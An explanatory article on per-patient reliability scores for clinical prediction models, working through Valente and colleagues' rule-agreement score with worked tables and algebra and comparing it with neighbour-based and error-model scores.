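# Per-patient reliability scores in clinical decision support, and whether they track misclassification

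## What a reliability score is meant to say about one patient

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information about a particular patient when they need to make a decision. Much of it contains a clinical prediction model, which is a formula or machine-learning program that uses facts such as age, blood results and scan measurements to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will have an event such as a stroke. Some of these systems also give each result a reliability score, which should be higher when the result is more likely to be correct.

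Valente, Paredes and Henriques (2021), in *Personalized and Reliable Decision Sets*, tested one such score on three public datasets. They want a physician to be able to trust the output when the score is high, and to examine the case more carefully before accepting it when the score is low. Whether a score can be used this way depends on what it means for a prediction about one patient to be correct.

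### From a risk to a yes or a no

A model's output is usually a risk between 0 and 1, while the decision it supports is often a yes or a no. Patients whose estimated risk reaches a chosen threshold go into the positive class, and everyone else goes into the negative class. ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, has a commonly recommended threshold of 10%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that a surgeon who follows this threshold accepts up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour, because missing a cancer does far more harm than operating too extensively. In their view, a threshold should come from this kind of medical reasoning rather than from a search for the cut-off with the best statistics.

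A misclassification is a prediction that differs from the patient's true class. A false negative puts a sick patient in the negative class, and a false positive puts a well patient in the positive class. The ten patients below and their reliability scores are imaginary. The threshold is 50%.

| Patient | Estimated risk | Predicted class | Has the disease | Prediction | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
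| 1 | 0.02 | No | No | Right | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.05 | No | No | Right | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.08 | No | No | Right | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | No | No | Right | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.30 | No | Yes | Wrong | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.40 | No | No | Right | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.60 | Yes | No | Wrong | 0.3 |
| 8 | 0.70 | Yes | Yes | Right | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.80 | Yes | Yes | Right | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes | Right | 0.9 |

Four of the ten patients have the disease, so the prevalence is 40%. Four common measures can be calculated by counting rows, and all four change if the threshold drops to ADNEX's 10%.

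| Measure | Definition | Threshold 50% | Threshold 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification rate | Share of patients whose predicted class differs from the true one | 2/10 = 20% | 3/10 = 30% |
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with the disease who are in the positive class | 3/4 = 75% | 4/4 = 100% |
| Specificity | Share of patients without the disease who are in the negative class | 5/6 = 83% | 3/6 = 50% |
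| Balanced accuracy | Mean of sensitivity and specificity | 79% | 75% |

A program can't get a high balanced accuracy by always giving the more common answer. If it answered "no" for everybody, it would be right for six of these ten patients, and for 99 in 100 if only one in 100 had the disease, but its balanced accuracy would be 50% in both cases.

The remaining two measures use the risks directly and need no threshold. ROC AUC measures discrimination, the ability to give sick patients higher risks than well ones. It is the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher risk than a random patient without it. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. Patient 5, who has the disease, has a lower risk than healthy patients 6 and 7. The other 22 pairs are in the right order, so the ROC AUC is 22/24, or 0.92. A value of 0.5 would mean no discrimination.

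Calibration is agreement between the stated probability and the observed frequency. The six patients in the negative class have an average risk of 17%, and one of them has the disease. The four in the positive class average 75%, and three of them have it. The model is perfectly calibrated on this coarse check. Calibration can worsen while discrimination stays the same. In an extreme case given by Van Calster and colleagues, dividing every risk by 100 leaves the ROC AUC unchanged, although even the patient with the highest risk now falls below any sensible threshold.

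### Which patients are the errors?

Valente and colleagues give the example of a rule that predicts death for patients over 80 with more than one additional illness and survival for everyone else. If the rule was right for 90% of past patients, a conventional system gives it a weight of 0.9 for every new patient. About ten of the next hundred predictions will be wrong, but the weight describes accuracy across the whole group, so a clinician can't tell from it which ten. The clinician can either accept all hundred predictions, including the wrong ones, or check them all and save no work.

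Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, criticize accuracy and ROC AUC for averaging over very different kinds of patients. One of their examples is the Framingham score, a widely used estimate of heart disease risk, which has high overall accuracy but may underestimate early arterial disease in some women.

A reliability score should rank patients by how likely the model is to have misclassified them. Suppose the model misclassifies 10 of 100 patients, and eight of those errors fall among the 20 patients with the lowest scores. If a clinician rechecks those 20, the other 80 predictions contain only two errors, a rate of 2.5%. If the score were uninformative, the errors would be spread evenly and the 80 would still have an error rate of about 10%. The model's overall accuracy is the same in both cases. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021),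 in *Second opinion needed*, propose that medical models return "I don't know" for a patient when the uncertainty is large, so that a human expert can step in or order more tests.

The predicted class alone gives some indication of how likely a patient is to be misclassified. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 new patients at the 10% threshold, the overall misclassification rate was 21%. Van Calster and colleagues report that 164 of the 578 patients in the positive class had benign tumours and 20 of the 316 in the negative class had malignant ones, so positive predictions were wrong 28% of the time and negative predictions 6% of the time. A reliability score is useful only if it adds information beyond the predicted class.

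### Risk, repeatability and the reliability diagram

The risk is the number most easily mistaken for a reliability score. Patient 1's risk is only 2%, but the model's "no" is very dependable. If the model is calibrated, 98 of 100 such patients don't have the disease, and "no" is correct for all 98. At a threshold of 50%, the least dependable answers are for patients with risks near 50%.

When the decision threshold is low, most patients just above it are misclassified. At ADNEX's 10% threshold, a patient with a 12% risk of malignancy is classified as malignant, yet 88 of 100 such patients have benign tumours. This doesn't mean anyone made a mistake, because choosing a 10% threshold means accepting those false alarms in advance.

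If a model's risks were exactly right for every combination of patient characteristics, the risk alone would give the chance of error, and a score computed from the same characteristics would add nothing. Van Calster and colleagues consider that standard unachievable in practice. Models that perform equally well overall can also give the same patient quite different risks, as *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) found for ovarian tumours. A separate score could therefore add information. Patients 2 and 3 in the table have almost the same risk, 5% and 8%, but reliability scores of 0.8 and 0.3.

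Repeatability is whether a test gives the same answer twice. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance defines it as "the closeness of agreement of repeated measurements taken under the same conditions". This definition doesn't require the answers to be correct, so a program that answered "no" for everyone would be perfectly repeatable. Researchers can measure agreement without knowing any patient's diagnosis. In *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy*, for instance, a program gave the same result on two photographs from the same visit for 79% of patients.

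In *Automated Echocardiographic Detection of Heart Failure With Preserved Ejection Fraction*, a program that detects a form of heart failure from ultrasound video gave the same output every time it analyzed the same clip twice. Its sensitivity was only about 84% to 88%, and its specificity 78% to 82%, across a series of checks, so a repeatable output can still be wrong. When the program analyzed two different clips of the same patient, its result changed between positive and negative for 6 of 82 patients. One of the two results must be wrong for each of those six, so disagreement is evidence of error, though agreement is much weaker evidence of correctness. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, ran language models 100 times on each of several hundred diagnostic cases and found no correlation between repeatability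 and diagnostic accuracy.

The name "reliability diagram" causes confusion because statisticians often use "reliable" to mean "calibrated", as *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) does. The diagram plots the observed frequency of an event against its predicted probability. If a model is calibrated, the event should occur in about 80% of cases with a prediction of about 0.80, and the points should lie on or near the diagonal. A reliability score calls for a different plot, the error curve, which plots the misclassification rate against the score. The curve should fall as the score increases.

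A model can look perfect on the first plot and still provide no information for the second. If it assigns a risk of 40% to all ten patients in the table, four of whom have the disease, the first plot has a single point, exactly on the diagonal. Every patient gets a "no", which is wrong for four of them, and because all ten have the same risk, nothing distinguishes those four from the other six.

### One prediction has one outcome

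The biopsy result shows that the prediction for a patient was either right or wrong. Patient 3 had a low reliability score and a correct prediction. This does not count against the score, because a prediction with a low score can still be correct. An error after a high score would not refute the score either, unless the score guaranteed a correct prediction.

Risks themselves have the same difficulty. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Outcome Indistinguishability* that five-year survival is not a repeatable event, so each patient supplies only one outcome. They add that outcomes alone do not even reveal whether chance played any part. A patient who died may have had a 30% or a 100% probability of dying, and the record would look the same.

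Counting over many cases avoids this problem. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) describes a weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain every evening. We can check her forecasts by taking all the days for which she announced 30% and seeing whether it rained on about 30% of them. This requires no "true" probability for any single day.

Reliability scores have to be checked the same way, by grouping patients with similar scores and counting the wrong predictions. In the table, four patients (3, 5, 6 and 7) have scores below 0.5, and two of their predictions are wrong. None of the six predictions with higher scores is wrong. Lower scores go with more errors in this table, as they should, but with so few patients, one error in the higher-scoring group would raise its misclassification rate from zero to 17%.

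Small groups make error rates hard to estimate in real studies too. *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, a 2026 study of a program that identifies brain tumours on MRI scans, groups 450 predictions by the program's confidence. Of the 435 predictions with confidence above 0.9, 15 were wrong (3.4%). Of the 15 with confidence between 0.7 and 0.9, four were wrong (27%). Errors were more common at lower confidence, as they should be, but four errors in 15 predictions are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 52%. Most of the errors were in the upper group because nearly all the predictions were, so a clinician who rechecked only the lower group would have found four of the 19 errors.

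Researchers can avoid dividing patients into groups by treating error as the outcome and calculating the ROC AUC of the reliability score for predicting it. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), a study of Parkinsonian disorders, reports an AUC of 0.83 for one simple score. Like a comparison between groups, this value describes many patients together. It means that a randomly chosen wrong prediction was rated less reliable than a randomly chosen correct one 83% of the time.

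A reliability score is "per-patient" in that the clinic receives one number for each person, but the evidence behind that number comes from groups. Myers and colleagues call their score "patient-specific", but their first requirement is that it identify subgroups in which the model performs poorly. One of their main tests compares the 1% of patients with the worst scores against the other 99%. Dawid uses "individualized", as distinct from "individual", for a risk based on the frequency among people who resemble the patient. The term fits reliability scores just as well.

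The error rate we assign to a patient also depends on which group we choose. Barreñada and colleagues note that any patient belongs to an infinite number of subgroups, each with its own frequency of disease, and they conclude that truly individual risks do not exist. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it applies to error rates too. Patient 3 belongs both to the group with reliability scores below 0.5, where half the predictions were wrong, and to the group with risks below 10%, where all three predictions were right. Both counts are correct, but neither describes patient 3 alone. Two sound scores can therefore differ for the same patient. A clinician can learn from a score of 0.3 how often the model was wrong for earlier patients with scores near 0.3, if someone has counted those errors.

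## A score built from agreement among rules, and its test on three datasets

Valente and colleagues made such a count in a 2021 paper for a workshop on interpretable machine learning in healthcare. Their system combines a small set of rules into one prediction. It computes the reliability score by comparing the rules that point to disease or death with those that point the other way.

### Rules with an output for every patient

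The rule about patients over 80 with more than one additional illness is a two-way rule because it predicts death for these patients and survival for everyone else. A one-way version would have no output for a 47-year-old. Valente and colleagues prefer two-way rules because the next step requires knowing whether each rule was right for each past patient. A one-way rule might apply to only a few patients, and if it was right for all of them, there would be no errors to learn from.

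Doctors can write the rules from the clinical literature, or a program can find them in data. The three-dataset test used a program, with a method from *Improving the compromise between accuracy, interpretability and personalization of rule-based machine learning* (Valente, Henriques and colleagues, 2021). The method starts with a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each sort patients by a series of yes-or-no questions. Each route from a tree's first question to a final answer contains at most three questions and becomes a rule. One rule for diabetes outputs "no diabetes" for patients who have had at most six pregnancies, have a glucose level of at most 124.5 and are at most 34 years old, and "diabetes" for everyone else.

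A hundred trees of this size can produce up to 800 rules. LASSO, a form of regression, then shrinks the weights of uninformative or redundant rules to zero and selects the few with the highest weights. On heart disease data, three rules gave a ROC AUC of 0.82, ten gave 0.89 and twenty gave 0.90. An unrestricted random forest also reached 0.90, but with about 1,230 rules, far more than a physician could read.

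### Predicting whether a rule is right

The system then estimates how likely each rule is to be correct for the current patient. For past patients, it is known whether the rule was correct, as in this imaginary example from Valente and colleagues for the rule about patients over 80.

| Patient | Age | Additional illnesses | Rule's output | Outcome | Rule correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 3 | Death | Death | Yes |
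| B | 47 | 1 | Survival | Death | No |
| C | 82 | 0 | Survival | Survival | Yes |
| D | 86 | 2 | Death | Survival | No |

Each rule has its own correctness model, which learns to predict the last column from the patients' characteristics. Valente and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. For a new patient, each model gives a predicted correctness between 0% and 100%.

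### The vote and the score

Valente and colleagues illustrate the next step with an invented patient, an 86-year-old man who doesn't smoke, has two additional illnesses and once had a stroke.

| Rule (survival for everyone else) | Output for this man | Predicted correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Death if over 80 with more than one additional illness | Death | 66% |
| Death if more than three additional illnesses | Survival | 42% |
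| Death if male and a smoker | Survival | 54% |
| Death if male, over 65 and with a previous stroke | Death | 95% |

Two rules predict death and two predict survival. In a simple weighted vote, each rule counts in proportion to its predicted correctness. The rules predicting death have 66 + 95 = 161 of the 257 points, so death gets 63% of the vote.

The reliability score uses the same numbers differently:

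Reliability score = | mean predicted correctness of the positive rules − mean predicted correctness of the negative rules |

The vertical bars mean the sign is dropped. The death rules average 80.5% and the survival rules 48.0%, so the score is 32.5%, which Valente and colleagues call considerably low. They reason that contradictory rules cannot all be right. If both sides have similar predicted correctness, there is little basis for choosing between them, whereas a large gap makes one side much more believable.

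The paper presents the simple weighted vote as an example, but its experiments used a different vote from the same group's study of heart patients, *A New Approach for Interpretability and Reliability in Clinical Risk Prediction* (Valente, Henriques and colleagues, 2021). Each rule that predicts death adds its predicted correctness to a total, and each rule that predicts survival subtracts it. Dividing the total by the number of rules gives (66 − 42 − 54 + 95)/4 = 16.25% for the man above. Rescaling this average from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1 gives 0.58. A logistic regression fitted to past patients then converts the result into a risk.

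The man's score of 32.5% is exactly twice his signed average. In the heart study, Valente and colleagues show that this always happens when equal numbers of rules vote each way. A clinician who already knows the vote can therefore learn more from the score only when the numbers are unequal.

### The test on public data

The first dataset, Heart, is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988), with 303 patients and 13 features such as age, chest pain type and cholesterol. The task is to predict whether a coronary artery has narrowed by more than half. Breast is the same repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995), with 569 breast masses. Its 30 features describe cell nuclei in images of needle samples, and the task is to tell malignant masses from benign ones.

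Mammo has the same task but uses X-ray findings. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mammographic Mass* (2007) describes 516 benign and 445 malignant masses using five features, including the physicians' rating of how suspicious the mass looked. The repository marks this rating as non-predictive, and Valente and colleagues don't state whether they used it.

They created ten rules for each dataset and tested the system by 5-fold cross-validation. They divided the patients into five parts, built the system on four, tested it on the fifth, and rotated until every part had served as the test set. They repeated the whole procedure five times. The table compares their personalized vote with two simpler ways of combining the same rules.

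| Dataset | Cases | ROC AUC, all rules equal | ROC AUC, rules weighted by overall accuracy | ROC AUC, personalized vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 303 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Breast | 569 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Mammo | 961 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Personalization clearly improved discrimination on Heart and Mammo. Part of the reason may be that the correctness models use the original measurements, while the simpler votes use only the rules' yes-or-no outputs. The workshop paper doesn't compare the method with an ordinary logistic regression on the same measurements, but the heart study does, and the logistic regression did slightly better there, with a ROC AUC of 83% against 81%. The personalized weights may therefore mostly recover information lost when the measurements were turned into rules.

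Valente and colleagues then grouped the predictions by reliability score, in steps of ten percentage points, and plotted the misclassification rate for each group. On all three datasets the rate was high for scores of 0 to 10%, fell as the score rose, and came close to zero at 90 to 100%. They report very few errors above a score of 40% on Breast, where balanced accuracy was 95%. The other two datasets still had errors at scores above 40%, which the researchers attribute to weaker overall performance.

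The curves show that the score tracks errors on these datasets, although a test set from Heart has only about 61 patients across ten bins. Valente and colleagues didn't plot the same curve for a simpler score, such as the distance between the predicted risk and the decision threshold, so the curves don't show whether the reliability score tracks errors better than the predicted risk does.

### The score under perfect correctness models

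Neither paper works out what the score would be if the correctness models made no mistakes, but the algebra is short. Let p be the probability that a patient belongs to the positive class, given all the recorded characteristics. A rule that votes positive is correct exactly when the patient is positive, so its true chance of being correct is p. A rule that votes negative is correct with probability 1 − p. If every correctness model were perfect, all the positive rules would have a predicted correctness of p and all the negative rules 1 − p. The score would be:

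| p − (1 − p) | = | 2p − 1 |

If the system always predicted the likelier class, it would be wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. In terms of the score:

Misclassification rate = (1 − score)/2

| Probability of the positive class (p) | Score | Misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 60% or 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 70% or 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 90% or 10% | 80% | 10% |
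| 100% or 0% | 100% | 0% |

A score of zero means the prediction has a 50% chance of being correct, and the man's score of 32.5% would correspond to a 66% chance. The score is therefore not the probability that the prediction is correct, though Valente and colleagues describe it as a probability.

Real correctness models are imperfect, but each still gives an indirect estimate of the patient's risk of death. For the 86-year-old man, the two death rules imply risks of 66% and 95%, which average 80.5%. The survival rules have predicted correctness of 42% and 54%, which imply risks of 58% and 46%, with an average of 52%. The midpoint of the two averages is 66.25%, and the score is twice its distance from 50%, again 32.5%.

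So the score doesn't measure how much the estimates disagree. If all four estimates had been 66.25%, the score would still be 32.5%, although estimates ranging from 46% to 95% give much more reason for doubt.

The Breast result gives a rough check of the formula. For scores between 40% and 50%, the formula gives an error rate of 25% to 30%, but Valente and colleagues found very few errors in that range. The predicted correctness values must have been too low there. A clinician therefore needs the observed error curve, rather than the formula, to convert a score into an error rate.

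Logistic regression also makes perfect correctness models unlikely. If a disease's risk rises from 10% at age 50 to 50% at 70 and 90% at 90, a rule that predicts it in everyone over 70 is right for 90% of patients at either end of this range but for only half of those near 70. A logistic regression on age can't reproduce this dip because its estimates can only rise or only fall with age, so it would overstate the rule's correctness for the patients who are hardest to classify. In the heart study, Valente and colleagues also tried a neural network, which can fit such a dip, and found no significant difference in discrimination. They don't report whether it changed the reliability score.

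### Unanimous rules and the losing side

The score is undefined when all the rules agree. If ten rules vote positive and none negative, the second average is zero divided by zero. Neither paper gives a convention for this case, even though unanimity might seem the best reason for confidence. Setting the missing average to zero would inflate the score. With perfect models and p = 60%, ten unanimous positive rules would then score 60%, whereas the formula for perfect models gives 20%.

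Another problem is that the score doesn't depend on which side won the vote. Suppose eight rules vote positive, two vote negative, and p is 30%. Perfect correctness models give each positive rule a 30% probability of being correct and each negative rule 70%. The simple weighted vote gives the positive side 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 points and the negative side 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, so it is 63% positive. The score is 40%, which should mean an error rate of 30%. But the system has predicted positive, the less likely class, so it is wrong with probability 70%.

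The voting method used in the experiments has the same problem. The signed average is (2.4 − 1.4)/10 = 0.1, or 0.55 after rescaling, which is still on the positive side. With perfect models, both methods favour the positive class whenever p is larger than the share of rules that vote negative. Here that share is 20%, so both favour the positive class for a patient with a 30% risk.

The final logistic regression can move the cut-off and might make this prediction negative. It can't correct such cases in general, because it gives the same risk to every patient with the same vote. For example, a second patient with five rules on each side and p = 60% also has a signed average of 0.1.

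| Patient | Positive and negative rules | p | Rescaled vote | Score | Error if predicted positive | Error if predicted negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 and 2 | 30% | 0.55 | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Second | 5 and 5 | 60% | 0.55 | 20% | 40% | 60% |

Both patients must get the same predicted class. If that class is positive, the first patient has the higher reliability score and the higher chance of being misclassified.

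Valente and colleagues consider it a strength that two patients with the same risk can have different reliability scores. In this example the scores contain extra information, but only because the vote mixes the patient's probability with a count of rules. Keeping the sign of the difference would help, because the first patient's difference would then be −40%, which points to the negative class and reveals the conflict with a positive prediction.

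These constructed cases may be uncommon. LASSO selects rules informative about the outcome, so a patient with eight positive rules out of ten will usually have a high probability of disease. Neither study reports how often the vote and the signed difference point in opposite directions.

### Death within 30 days of a coronary emergency

The heart study covers 1,111 patients whom two Portuguese hospitals admitted with acute coronary syndrome, a group of emergencies that includes heart attacks and unstable angina. Within 30 days, 55 of them (4.95%) died. The system had six rules, each based on one risk factor. They predicted death for patients who:

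- had a STEMI, a type of heart attack identified on the electrocardiogram
- were 67 or older
- had a systolic blood pressure below 135
- had a heart rate of 83 or more
- were in Killip class II or higher, a grading of heart failure
- had previously had a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain

For the typical survivor, the score has no value. Survivors had a median age of 64, blood pressure of 140 and heart rate of 75, and most had no STEMI, were in Killip class I and had never had a stroke. A patient with all these characteristics gets six votes for survival and none for death.

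Valente and colleagues randomly divided the patients 1,000 times, each time using 80% to build the system and the other 222 patients to test it. The misclassification rate fell as the score rose. Every prediction with a score of 90% or more was correct, but fewer than 1% of patients scored that high. About 55% of patients scored below 30%, and only about 12% scored 70% or more. Valente and colleagues conclude that for patients scoring 70% or more, physicians "may trust the algorithm output almost blindly".

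That advice is too strong, because the curve combines two different kinds of error. The system classified patients with a risk of 7% or more as high-risk, and the geometric mean of its sensitivity and specificity was 74%. If both were 74%, a test group with 11 deaths would contain about 55 false alarms and three missed deaths. The error curve therefore mainly reflects false alarms, and gives little information about how often patients classified as low-risk die.

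The paper gives the example of a real patient, a 72-year-old with a STEMI, a heart rate of 99 and a previous stroke. The system estimated a 39% risk of death, classified the patient as high-risk and gave a reliability of 72%. If the risk is calibrated, 61 of 100 such patients survive, and the study would count all 61 as misclassified. The 72% also appears to be a mistake. Four rules vote for death with an average predicted correctness of 83.25%, and two vote for survival with an average of 35%, so the formula gives 48%. The published figure could come from printing the rescaled vote (71.9%) by accident or from leaving out the Killip rule (72.25%).

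How the team trained the correctness models also affects what the score means. With so few deaths, rules that predict survival would have looked correct for almost everyone, so the team randomly removed survivors from the training data until 1.5 remained for each death. This raised the odds of death about 13-fold, so a patient with a true risk of 7.2% has a 50% risk in the altered data. Perfect correctness models would give that patient a score of zero. The patient's true risk is close to the 7% threshold, where classifications should be least certain.

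The drawback is that the error-rate formula now applies to the altered data rather than to the hospitals' patients. With perfect models, a score of 80% would mean a 10% error rate in the altered data for both predicted classes. Among real patients, low-risk predictions with that score would be wrong less than 1% of the time, and high-risk predictions about 59% of the time.

Valente and colleagues acknowledge that the system still needed testing on patients from elsewhere. A follow-up paper, *Interpretability, personalization and reliability of a machine learning based clinical decision support* (Valente, Paredes, Henriques and colleagues, 2022), used the same 1,111 patients. Sousa, Paredes and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning models' assessment*, applied a version of the rule-based method to 1,544 coronary patients from a hospital in Coimbra. They assessed trust in other ways, such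 as checking whether similar patients got the same prediction and whether the most influential risk factors matched clinical evidence.

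## Other scores and what each one measures

A score based on agreement among rules works only for a model made of rules. Other scores work with almost any model that outputs a risk. Researchers describe most of them with the same few words, such as reliability, trust and uncertainty, but the scores measure different things. Some estimate the chance that the predicted class is wrong. Others measure how many similar patients the training data contained, how far a second model's prediction differs, or how much the predicted risk would change if the model were trained on a different sample of patients. A prediction can do well on one measure and badly on another.

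### Likelihood of error

The simplest score uses only the predicted risk and the decision threshold, and it rises with the distance between them. If the threshold is 50% and the model is calibrated, the misclassification rate at a given distance is 50% minus that distance.

This conversion fails at other thresholds. The table uses ADNEX's threshold of 10% and again assumes a calibrated model.

| Risk | Predicted class | Distance from threshold | Chance of error |
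|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | No | 8 points | 2% |
| 9% | No | 1 point | 9% |
| 12% | Yes | 2 points | 88% |
| 18% | Yes | 8 points | 82% |
| 60% | Yes | 50 points | 40% |

At a threshold of 10%, risks of 2% and 18% are equally far from the threshold, but their error rates are 2% and 82%. The probability of the predicted class, which is the risk for a "yes" and one minus the risk for a "no", is a better score here than distance from the threshold. The two scores rank patients identically when the threshold is 50%. At 10%, the probability of the predicted class correctly gives a low score to a "yes" for a risk just above the threshold.

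When there are more than two possible diagnoses, the probability of the predicted class is the highest probability the model assigns to any class. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* compares this score with more elaborate ones. Its model classifies 3,434 participants in a Canadian research network as having Parkinson's disease, one of a group of atypical disorders, or no disease. A typical participant's record was missing about three quarters of its entries.

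The researchers used the area under the risk–coverage curve to measure how well each score ranks errors. A smaller area means a better ranking. To calculate it, they ordered the predictions from most to least reliable, found the error rate among the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, and averaged these rates. Suppose one of four predictions is wrong. If the score ranks it last, the error rates are 0%, 0%, 0% and 25%, and the area is 0.06. If the score ranks it first, the rates are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, and the area is 0.52.

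Three simple scores did almost equally well over all test predictions. The area was 0.0270 for the highest probability, 0.0273 for the gap between the two highest probabilities, and 0.0278 for entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the three diagnoses.

The study's own proposal, the Support Reliability Score, comes from a second model that predicts whether the first one is wrong. It combines six warning signs:

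- the entropy of the three probabilities
- the closeness of the two highest probabilities
- disagreement between the two models that make up the main one
- the amount of missing information, with more weight on the more informative entries
- similarity to a prediction based only on which entries are missing
- the change in the prediction under other assumptions about the missing entries

The researchers rescaled each sign to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a logistic regression to past predictions, with error as the outcome. They allowed no negative weights, so a stronger warning sign can never raise the score. If the estimated probability of error is r, then:

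Support Reliability Score = 100 × (1 − r)

An estimated error probability of 7% gives a score of 93. Unlike the rule-agreement score, this number is meant as the chance of being correct.

The main comparison used 2,882 test predictions for which a separate statistical procedure had narrowed the possibilities to one diagnosis. The six-part score ranked errors worse than one simple score chosen on the training data, with an area of 0.0096 against 0.0084 (lower is better), and ranked them better in only three of the 15 test splits. But its error probabilities were more accurate by both the Brier score (the mean squared difference between a probability and what happened) and log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

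These two results are compatible. For example, two equally large groups of predictions might have true error rates of 2% and 10%. A score that estimates 20% and 30% ranks the groups correctly but greatly overstates both error rates. A score that estimates 6% for every prediction has a much better Brier score but can't rank them. A clinic needs a correct ranking to choose its least reliable predictions for rechecking, but it needs accurate estimates to tell a patient the chance of error.

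The study does not establish why four additional kinds of information made the ranking worse. One possible reason is that the fitting procedure penalized large weights, which tends to spread weight over overlapping signs when relying on the strongest would work better. The comparison is also flawed because, for 8.3% of the 2,882 predictions, the second model had learned to predict errors in a different diagnosis from the one being tested. This mismatch affected the simple score too, since that score came from the same original probabilities.

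Correia (2025), in *Estimating Pointwise Reliability of Machine Learning Predictions in Clinical Context*, points out that a second model's own reliability is also in question. Correia's master's project at the Coimbra Institute of Engineering instead tests scores based on similar past patients.

### Familiarity and local accuracy

These scores are based on two principles. The density principle is that a prediction is more likely to be correct if the training data contain many patients close to the new one. The local fit principle is that a prediction is more likely to be correct if the model performed well on the training patients closest to the new one. Only local fit requires those patients' outcomes.

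Correia compared five scores on two datasets. One has 4,412 patients of a private hospital in Indonesia, and the task is to predict inpatient or outpatient care from blood tests, age and sex. The other has 1,363 coronary patients from Coimbra with complete records, about 30% of whom died. Its predictors come from GRACE, a widely used score for the risk of death after a coronary emergency. Correia used a plain logistic regression so that there would be plenty of errors to detect. The model's accuracy was 72% on the Indonesian data and 76% on the coronary data, with ROC AUCs of 0.76 and 0.80.

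All five scores depend on how closeness between patients is defined. Correia rescaled every measurement to run from 0 to 1 and used straight-line distance. On the treatment data, patients within 0.107 of each other counted as neighbours, and a patient needed nine neighbours to get the maximum density score. Because sex is coded as 0 or 1, a man and a woman are always at least 1 apart and can never be neighbours, however similar their blood tests. White cell counts run from 1.1 to 76.6, so two patients who differ only in that one has a normal count of 5 and the other a raised count of 12 are just 0.09 apart after rescaling, and count as neighbours.

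Two of the scores group the training patients into dense clusters without using their outcomes. A new patient who falls outside every cluster scores 0. Otherwise, the score rises with the size of the patient's cluster, up to 1. One version uses subtractive clustering, which picks the patient with the most close neighbours as a centre, makes nearby patients less likely to be picked as the next centre, and repeats. The other uses DBSCAN, which starts a cluster from any patient with enough close neighbours and keeps adding nearby patients.

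The distance score counts only the neighbours whose true class matches the new patient's predicted class:

Distance score = matching neighbours / 9, with a maximum of 1

The Interpretable Confidence Measure (ICM) takes a fixed number of nearest neighbours and gives closer ones more weight. The score is the average weight of the neighbours that match the predicted class minus the average weight of those that don't, or 0 if the difference is negative.

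The density and local fit score multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1:

Score = density × data agreement × model agreement

Density is the number of neighbours divided by nine, with a maximum of 1. Data agreement is the share of neighbours whose true class matches the new patient's predicted class. Model agreement is the share of neighbours for whom the model predicts that same class. If a patient has six neighbours, five with a matching true class and all six with a matching prediction, the score is 6/9 × 5/6 × 6/6 = 0.56.

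Correia repeated the test on ten random splits of each dataset and calculated the error rate for each tenth of the scale, separately for the two predicted classes. The percentages below come from Correia's average counts, which cover about 442 test patients per split for the treatment data and 137 for the coronary data.

| Score | Treatment: scores of 0–0.1 | Treatment: scores above 0.9 | Coronary: scores of 0–0.1 | Coronary: scores above 0.9 | Did errors fall as the score rose? |
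|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtractive clustering | 92% | 6% | 85% | 11% | No consistent fall |
| DBSCAN | 69% | 15% | 86% | 4% | No consistent fall |
| Distance | 20% | 30% | 28% | 34% | Only for the less common class |
| ICM | 60% | 0% | 51% | 0% | Yes, but scores rarely passed 0.5 |
| Density and local fit | 24% | 6% | 28% | 14% | Yes, with some fluctuation |

The clustering scores failed on both datasets, leaving most patients outside every cluster. On the treatment data, predictions of outpatient care were no more accurate for patients with the highest scores than for those with the lowest. Correia tuned both methods to find as many clusters as possible, which may have favoured small clusters that few new patients fall into. A more basic weakness is that patients in a dense cluster can have different outcomes, in which case having many similar patients doesn't make a prediction more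 reliable.

The distance score has a related problem. If 12 of a patient's 30 neighbours match the predicted class, the distance score is 1 because 12 is more than nine, even though most similar patients belonged to the other class. The density and local fit score divides by all 30 neighbours, so it cannot exceed 12/30 = 0.4. For patients with nine neighbours or fewer, the distance score equals density times data agreement, and the two methods differ only by model agreement. Much of the difference in their results must therefore come from patients with more than nine neighbours. On the treatment data, 127 of about 330 predictions of outpatient care had a distance score above 0.9, and their error rate was about the same as in the lowest score interval.

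Correia considers ICM effective but too restrictive, and its formula limits how high the score can go. When all the neighbours are equally far away, each has a weight of about 0.37, so the score is only 0.37 even if they all match the predicted class. The score also ignores how many neighbours are on each side, because it subtracts the average weight of the opposing neighbours from that of the matching ones. Nine matching neighbours and one opposing neighbour at the same distance give a score of 0.37 − 0.37 = 0. The rule-agreement score has the same weakness because it also subtracts one average from another.

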